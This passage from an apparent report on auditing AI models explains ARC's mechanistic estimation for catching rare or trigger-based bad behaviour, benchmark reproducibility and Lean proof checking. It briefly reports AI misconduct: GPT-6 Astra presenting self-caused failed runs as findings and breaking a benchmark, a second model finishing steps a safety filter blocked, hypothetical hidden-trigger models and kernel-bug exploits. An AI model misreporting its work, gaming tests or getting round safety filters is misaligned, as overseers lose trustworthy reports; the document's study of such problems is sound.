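A very small network shows the steps. It has two independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

1. The first layer multiplies by the weights. Neuron A is 0.6 times the first input plus 0.8 times the second, and neuron B is 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
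2. Both neurons then apply ReLU. For a Gaussian input, a formula gives the exact results: each neuron now has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.
3. The next layer calculates A minus half of B. The average is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and the variance is 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.43.
4. A second ReLU follows. The exact average now depends on the full shape of the distribution, which is no longer Gaussian, because A and B are each zero half the time.

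If the method treats the distribution as Gaussian anyway, it estimates the final average as 0.372, while the true value is 0.323. Correcting for the third cumulant gives 0.359, and correcting for the fourth as well gives 0.344. The first estimate is poor because the last neuron adds up only two numbers. In a network 256 neurons wide, each neuron adds up 256 numbers, and sums of many weakly related numbers are usually close to Gaussian, so the corrections are smaller and the first estimate is much better.

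Multiplying by weights changes cumulants according to exact rules. For ReLU, the method approximates the function with the first terms of its Hermite polynomial series. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates.

Simply cutting off the series doesn't work, so Wu and colleagues make two adjustments. Two different neurons usually have a small covariance, which shrinks as the network gets wider, so the terms that the method drops are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink, so the first adjustment is to treat separately, and more accurately, any cumulant that involves the same neuron more than once. The second, used when K is odd, is to track one extra number that summarises part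 of the next order. When they tested the method without these adjustments, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

They also found a way to compress the largest table. The compressed table gives the same final answer and, for wide enough networks, cuts the computing time by a factor of about n, the network's width.

### How much faster than sampling

Running a network of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². In May 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that the compressed version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and a mean squared error of one millionth, sampling takes about a trillion multiplications per layer, while the new method takes about a billion, times a constant that depends on the number of layers.

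The theorem covers random weights, a fixed number of layers and errors of about 1/n² or smaller. It also requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend the proof to general activation functions.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested its method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, and the paper reports no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware.

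ARC has also matched sampling on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for estimating, for example, the share of possible answers that satisfy a random 3-SAT problem.

### Estimating the chance of rare events

Wu and colleagues' estimates of rare events are the result most relevant to a claim that a model will never do something. They replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a test of whether a neuron's value is above 3, then used cumulant propagation to estimate how often it is. They gave this method about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. If the event never occurred in that many runs, one could conclude from the 3/n rule only that its probability is below about 0.05%. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, and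 it beat every other method they tried down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

An earlier attempt on small language models was less successful. Hilton describes experiments estimating how often models with one to four layers would give the highest logit to a randomly chosen word, such as "tree". The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the model's internal numbers beat simple sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which tries inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having chosen them.

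Rare-event estimates could help with the model that behaves badly only when it concludes the year is 2032. Testers could randomise the president's name and other details in articles from that year, instead of having to produce a convincing set. A tiny fraction of the combinations would look real to the model, and testers could estimate the probability of bad behaviour across all of them. If three neurons each detected one detail and the bad behaviour required all three to fire, an algorithm might find that combination in the weights even if no sample triggered it.

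ARC ultimately wants to train models using mechanistic estimates. Ordinary training can't correct a dangerous behaviour that never occurs in its samples, but training could also reduce an estimate of that behaviour's probability. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used only mechanistic estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

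### From random weights to trained ones

The biggest gap in ARC's results is that they are for networks with random weights, and M's weights are not random. In a random network, the numbers in each layer are nearly Gaussian, so it is enough to track the simplest departures from a Gaussian. Training can make a few high-order cumulants very important, and an algorithm can't track every high-order cumulant, because a table of just the tenth-order ones for a layer of 256 neurons would have 256^10 entries, about 10^24.

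ARC's proposed solution is to give the estimator "advice", extra information about which departures to track. A second algorithm would update the advice after each step of training. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which the random network is the starting case and each training step leads to the next case. If creating the advice took as long as training, the developer's computing bill would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

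The advice might be a recipe for producing similar weights. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself, so the rules of the games, the training program and a random seed are in principle a complete description of its weights. That description is short but very slow to use, and an estimator would need faster versions. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from June 2026, describes many of these ideas as half-baked. It says that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

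Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. The same account suggests learning about the inputs from samples while analysing the model from its weights. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, or even to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped people's questions for that purpose.

### The 2026 estimation contest

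In June 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Contestants submitted a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs using a fixed number of operations. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

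The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equal to about 65,000 ordinary runs. Sampling did better than the organisers had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

Many contestants improved on plain sampling by choosing the inputs carefully, for example in opposite pairs whose errors partly cancel. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a sampling-free entry by Team Puffi that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%. The entry's error was still about eight times that of sampling with a well-chosen set of inputs. Two entries had scores that no published technique could explain, and both disappeared from the top of the leaderboard after a final check.

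Mechanistic methods did poorly mainly because of depth. One contestant's post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, compares a sampling-free method with ordinary sampling using the same amount of compute. The table gives the sampling-free method's error divided by sampling's, so a number below 1 means the sampling-free method was more accurate.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
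|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the size used in the first phase, the two methods were about equal, but the leading contestants used carefully chosen inputs, which work better than ordinary sampling. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This seems to have worked, since an entry based on third-order cumulants and a simplified fourth order was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on September 10. The organisers planned to decide the prizes by running each team's chosen program again on new networks, rather than by the public scores.

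### How an estimate can be wrong

A proof limits what can happen in the worst case, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong. In ARC's example of the catastrophe detector, if each of the three conditions is true of one answer in a million, a proof can establish without further assumptions that all three are true together at most once in a million answers. The estimate of one in 10^18 requires the conditions to be independent. If one secret trigger causes all three, the true probability could be a trillion times higher than the estimate.

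Even the theorem about cumulant propagation limits only the average error over random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a particular network. The error for an unlucky choice could be much larger, and someone who chose the weights deliberately could make it larger still.

ARC had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a condition that a computer could check. The squared error of sampling after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so the sum of these errors over t = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. Researchers could then have told AI systems to search for estimators with that property. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model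 found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which the researchers checked in Lean. The counterexample makes their main conjecture very likely false. They consider it a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling, and they still believe that principle.

ARC proposes to correct a wrong estimate by finding a better explanation. If a shared trigger makes the three conditions true together, the explanation should include it, and the estimator should then stop multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent. But a malicious trainer could try to hide the trigger. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would, and a trainer might be able to do the same to a network's weights. ARC therefore wants its algorithms to track the training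 and record each new structure as it forms. M's developer would have to give them access before M is finished.

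## Making a benchmark score reproducible and knowing what it measures

Neither proofs nor mechanistic estimates yet work for a model as large as M, so the main evidence of its ability is still a test score. Suppose the published test on which M scored 70% has 500 questions, so M answered 350 correctly. An auditor can ask whether a rerun gives 350 again, whether M would also get about 70% on 500 new questions of the same kind, and whether the test measures the ability it is named after. A model that had memorised the answers would get the same score on a rerun but might do worse on new questions. Even if a model also did well on new multiple-choice questions about medicine, it might not be much use to a doctor.

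### What changes a score on a rerun

Without one of the deterministic serving methods, a few of M's answers may change from run to run even at temperature 0. The software that runs the test can change many more of the recorded answers. It turns each question into a prompt, perhaps with some worked examples in front, and then extracts the answer from M's reply. If it takes the last capital letter from A to D as the answer, it will record D when M replies "C, because the evidence rules out D". A limit on the length of replies can distort the results even more, as Luv Verma's mathematics test showed.

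When answers are longer than a single letter, another language model often judges them, and it makes mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones. If M's true score is 70%, the measured score will be 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 20% = 74.6%. An auditor can mark a sample by hand to estimate the two rates, then solve for the true score: (74.6 − 20) / (98 − 20) = 0.70. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect judge for the stricter purpose of certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

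Agents make many decisions in a row, so their scores are less stable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different solutions. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer who published only the best of ten runs would gain about 2.3 points on average. According to the paper, reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

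An agent's score on a single task can vary far more between runs than its average score does. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. On one task worth 28 points, the same agent scored 0 in one run and 19 in another, even though the testers had reset the software to an identical state each time.

Repeated runs also help a reader tell a reliable agent from a lucky one. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. Two agents that both score about 50% in a single run can differ widely on these measures. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt would get about 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5, while an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest would get 50% on both.

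### Machines, harnesses and faulty tasks

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on version 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as the task exceeded the recommended allowance, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

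Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, under six resource limits. The score rose by 6 points between strict enforcement of the recommended allowance and no limit. Up to three times that allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, crashes fell by another 1.6 points but successes rose by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of data tools, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which skill the test measures.

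The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured this. It advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are known to match.

Defects in a benchmark's tasks can change its scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Anyone who compared a score from before the corrections with one from after could mistake the difference for progress.

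The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now use version numbers to prevent this. When the first number changes, models need to be rerun. When the second changes, the existing runs need to be regraded, and when the third changes, the old scores remain valid. For version 4.0, the maintainers set resources using Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours, so that the leading models rarely run out of time.

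Harnesses have produced the largest recent score differences. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center), is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. With reasoning effort set to "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. It scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

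According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared that 99.9% with 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra's best result was 62.7%. Comparing both models on that harness reduces Astra's lead from about 92 points to about 55.

Some scores reflect the work of two models. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, with a note that Opus 5 took over steps that Fable's safety filter blocked. This happened on 260 of the 657 tasks.

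### Error bars and fresh questions

If M's developer fixes all of this, M will get exactly 350 out of 500 every time. It would still get a different number on another 500 questions of the same kind. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. At 70%, it is about 8.4 points for 30 questions and 2.0 for 500. The true score is probably within about two standard errors, so the range is 54–86% for the short test and 66–74% for the long one. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 8,000 questions. (The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero, and the 3/n rule is a better guide.)

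Fixing the seed removes none of this error. It makes M repeat the same answers to the same questions, but the questions and answers are still samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits Wang (2025) with separating two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers. For example, suppose M has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, for an average of 70%. The variance per question is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from differences between questions and 0.17 from chance in M's answers.

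Asking every question ten times with different seeds and averaging the results cuts the variance from random sampling of answers from 0.17 to 0.017, which lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.1. More repeats can't lower it below 0.9, because the 500 questions stay the same. Ten runs with the same seed would give the same answers each time, so the standard error would stay at 2.0.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of repeated sampling but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the noise. M now answers some questions correctly 50% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always get some of these right and always get the others wrong. Its score would look steadier, but it would measure M at a setting that customers may not use.

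The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions came in groups of ten about the same 50 passages, a model that misunderstood a passage might get all ten wrong. If every group were entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would be only as informative as 50 questions, and the standard error would be 6.5 points instead of 2.0. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that accounting for such groups can make standard errors more than three times as large as those usually published. Messing (2026), whom *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites, found that published standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small. A published standard error of 2 points would then really be 3.3 to 5.

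### Comparing two models

Suppose another model, N, scores 73% on the same test as M. If an auditor knows only the two totals, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2.9 points, so N's lead could easily be due to chance.

With the results for each question, the auditor can compare the models more precisely. Suppose both models are right on 340 questions and both are wrong on 125, while N alone is right on 25 and M alone on 10. The 465 questions on which they agree don't help to separate them. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.2 points, so N's lead is about two and a half times the error. To get the same precision from separate sets of questions, each model would have to answer nearly 3,000. The gain in precision is smaller when the models more often succeed on different questions. If N alone were right on 65 and M alone on 50, the lead would still be 3 points,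 but the standard error would be 2.1.

Comparing many models on a leaderboard also raises the chance of finding false differences. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all 20 were equally good and an auditor tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes fitting one statistical model to all the results, and shows that the ordinary paired test is a special case of this method. A cruder remedy is to require much stronger evidence for each pair.

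### Leaked questions

Error bars measure random variation, so they don't show whether a model has seen the questions before. Test questions often end up on public websites where developers collect training data. Suppose M's training data contained 100 of the 500 questions with their answers, and M gets 95 of those right. Its 70% score means it got 350 right in total, so it got 255 of the other 400, or 64%. Rerunning the test would still give about 70%, even though M's score on unfamiliar questions is 6 points lower.

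Even if the developer shares the training data, a simple search for the questions misses translations and close paraphrases. An auditor can instead write 500 new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. The standard error of that comparison is about 3 points, so a gap of 6 points would barely be statistically significant. The new questions might also be harder by accident. To check, the auditor could give both sets to people, or to a model that finished training before the original test came out.

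Maintaining a benchmark increasingly includes removing leaked questions. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers dropped two tasks because solutions had appeared in public, and two more because the latest models all solved them every time, so those tasks no longer distinguished one model from another. Agents can also find shortcuts without a leak. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break a board-game benchmark.

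### Equal on an index, unequal at work

That benchmark belongs to Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met the standard on any task. Hong also found that models rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to use them as graders.

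The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there are few tasks. An October round of the same project used 11 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work. People who write benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of by what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. In the October round, models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented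 those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

A work score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the items on a grading list, and some items are much easier than others. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the average low, so comparing averages over time would understate progress.

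A single index number can also hide a difference that matters to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Mantell and Stewart's newsletter of October 23 lists Fable 5.1's overall score as 166, so anyone quoting the index should give the date.

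### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Some people read a high score as a measure of intelligence, which requires defining intelligence. In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. For example, two students may both score 70% on a Portuguese exam, one after 50 hours of study and the other after 500. By this definition, the first student is more intelligent, unless she started with more relevant knowledge, such as Spanish.

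In simplified form, Chollet's formula gives a system more credit for tasks that are less like those it has already seen, then divides that credit by the system's starting knowledge plus its experience. To apply the formula to M, an auditor would need a record of M's training, which developers rarely disclose. Without that record, a score of 70% could reflect quick learning or a vast amount of practice on similar questions.

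ARC Prize tries to design puzzles that practice does not help solve. They require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and the ones used for scoring are not public. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the aim as measuring how well a system generalises from a few examples to new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 also counts a player's actions to measure how much experience it needs within the game.

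ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. This is strong evidence that Astra learns new games efficiently once it starts playing. But Chollet's definition of efficiency also counts the knowledge and training a system had beforehand, which the action count leaves out. OpenAI may have trained Astra on the public games or on thousands of similar ones, so the result doesn't settle how efficient it is by that definition.

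ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. Scores rose very fast, however. An earlier leader on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

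### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize runs commercial models itself on a "semi-private" set of games. It doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them to a model's provider to run the test. Since the Astra result, ARC Prize has reported separately labeled scores from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard score compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter score measures what a model can do with its own company's tools. ARC Prize's testing software is open source, and its testing policy documents both methods.

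It also publishes the cost of each run, because a system can often score higher by spending more to try more possibilities. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 spent on its 62.7% run.

Under the annual contest's stricter rules, contestants submit programs, which the organisers run on a fully private set of puzzles. In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. With that many entries, some would do well on any visible leaderboard by luck, so the winner must be chosen using a hidden set. ARC Prize reported that the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while the best commercial model it had verified at the time scored 37.6% at $2.20. All the winning programs are open source, so outsiders can rerun them, but only on the public puzzles.

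### SuperARC and the shortest program

Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, reject tests built around human questions and expected answers. They argue that intelligence consists of finding short explanations that reproduce data and predict what comes next. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) had already proposed measuring progress by how well a system compresses data at each level of complexity.

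Ordinary compression software looks for statistical patterns, such as characters that occur often or sequences that repeat. It does well on 010101 repeated many times but poorly on the digits of pi, which look random even though a short program can generate them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million digits of pi have low complexity. A related quantity, algorithmic probability, is the chance that a randomly chosen program prints the string. Strings with short programs have high algorithmic probability, and a string's complexity is roughly the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability.

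Zenil's earlier work estimates that probability by running huge numbers of very small programs and counting their outputs. If one in eight of the programs that finish prints 0000 and one in 1,024 prints 0110, the estimated complexities of those strings are 3 bits and 10 bits. The Block Decomposition Method extends this to longer strings by cutting them into blocks. It adds up the complexity of each different block, plus the logarithm of how many times that block occurs. For a string made of four copies of 0000 and one of 0110, that gives 3 + 2 + 10 = 15 bits.

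One test for artificial superintelligence asks a model to continue sequences or to write programs that generate them. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a good program squares the numbers from 1 to 5. A program that prints those five numbers is also correct, but it compresses nothing and can't predict the next number, 36. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots of the time generally produced only such "print" solutions, and that newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team's hybrid system, which combines symbolic rules with machine learning, beat specialised prediction models on a simplified example.

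This design has some advantages for auditors. Anyone can check a model's answer without an AI judge, by running the program it wrote and measuring the program's length, and the supply of new sequences is unlimited. Leaks into training data are still a problem because the sequences with the shortest programs, such as the square numbers, also appear there most often.

The team goes further and argues that AI can progress only by combining language models with symbolic methods. Its theorem links prediction to compression by programs instead of by statistics, but that doesn't rule out a language model learning to find such programs. The results King's College London reported are also from April 2025. In ARC Prize's 2026 tests, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, using a shorthand it made up as it played, which is close to what SuperARC requires.

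A more basic objection is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, somebody could use it to write a short program that finds and prints the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. SuperARC's numbers are therefore approximations too, and they depend on which small programs the team ran and for how long. Chollet's formula has the same problem because it uses the lengths of shortest programs.

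The team's definition allows for this by crediting a system for approximating short explanations, without requiring it to find the shortest. This works well for comparing two models, because if both write correct programs for the same sequence, anyone can see which is shorter. It gives less support to SuperARC's claim about how far models are from an ideal intelligence, because the position of that ideal is an estimate and somebody may always find a shorter program.

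### What a score report should contain

Many benchmarks don't yet come with enough information for outsiders to judge them. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmark quality. Mantell and Stewart report that in one batch, reviewers rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others lacked the information needed for a verdict.

A score report should start with the record of the run, including the hash of the weights, the settings and the seeds. An outsider also needs the following:

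| What to include | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version of the test | Avoid comparing scores from before and after a correction |
| Exact prompts and the program that finds and marks the answers | Mark the saved answers again without running the model |
| Error rates of any AI judge on answers that people have marked | Correct the score for the judge's mistakes |
| Harness, tools, and limits on memory and time | Repeat an agent's run under the same conditions |
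| Every model that contributed, and its share of the tasks | Tell whose ability the score reflects |
| Number of runs and the result of each, including unpublished ones | Check that the score isn't the best of ten |
| Result for each question, and which questions belong together | Calculate the standard error and make paired comparisons |
| Searches for leaked questions, and scores on fresh ones | Judge how much of the score could be memory |
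| Cost of the run | See whether a higher score came from more computing |
| How the testers chose the people in any human comparison, and under what conditions they worked | Decide what "better than humans" means |

M's developer could then report that M averaged 70% over ten runs of the 500 questions, and that this average has a standard error of 1.1 points as an estimate of M's score on new questions of the same kind. Anyone with the results for each question could check both numbers in seconds.

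Owners of private tests can't publish the questions while a test is in use without risking a leak. As a compromise, they can publish a hash of the questions at the start and the questions themselves when they retire the test. Outsiders would have to wait until then to confirm that the questions had not changed and to mark the old answers again.

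## Checking the answer or the surrounding program instead of the model

For some tasks, a user can check whether a particular answer is right, which M's score of 70% doesn't show. If M replies that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it without knowing which model ran, whether the run can be repeated or what happened inside the model. A proof of inference would show that M produced those factors, but not that they are correct.

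An auditor can apply the same idea to much harder tasks without inspecting the model, by accepting only outputs that a small program can verify. The model can then be huge, secret or even malicious. The auditor has to trust the checker and know exactly what it checks.

### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

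In Lean, a proof is an object built from smaller proofs. Suppose Lean's library has a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even. That proof works like a function that takes a number and a proof that 4 divides it, and returns a proof that the number is even. To prove that 12 is even, a user supplies 12 and a proof that 4 divides 12. If the user supplied a proof that 3 divides 12 instead, Lean would reject it because the function requires a proof that 4 divides 12. A long proof has millions of these steps, and Lean checks each one just as mechanically.

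A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. Mathematicians, search programs and language models can find a proof by any method, but the finished proof must pass the kernel's check. According to Lean's reference manual, acceptance means that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the files it imports.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without giving a rule for picking it, and the other two concern when statements or objects count as equal. Anyone can declare more, so a file could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and in *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community asks authors to use only the standard ones.

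The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof, although Breitner has not seen any agent try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run several separately written checkers on the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

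### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only on a single line, apart from some well-understood points. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), there was no paper, only a four-page note and Lean source code. The code had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

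The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. The first was whether the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), long before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this one.

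The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis states that if zeta is zero at *s*, then *s* has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The exception for 1 looks odd because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one, and the exception keeps that arbitrary choice from affecting the hypothesis. A person has to notice a detail like this and decide that it is harmless.

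The second check was whether the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. The third was whether the code proves the vetted statement. An author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that a theorem with the right name means something else. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement matches the one Alpöge proved.

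For the fourth check, Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers examined the proof itself, and all accepted it. They worked from an export that contains no runnable code, because Lean source files can run programs while they compile, and malicious code might interfere with the check.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated much of this at the University of Waterloo. He scanned all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption and found that the theorems rest only on the three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

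None of these checks required Claude's weights, a random seed or a record of how it found the proof. Rubinstein used Claude to run his checks, but he published the scripts so that others can repeat them without it. To deceive everyone, Claude would have had to get a false proof past all of those checkers, including one that has been proved never to accept a false proof.

Mathematicians can be certain of the result and still not understand it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long in its second draft and still relied on the Lean code for 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. An auditor with a full trace of M's arithmetic is in a similar position, but for a theorem, certainty is worth a lot even without an explanation.

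### Proofs about software

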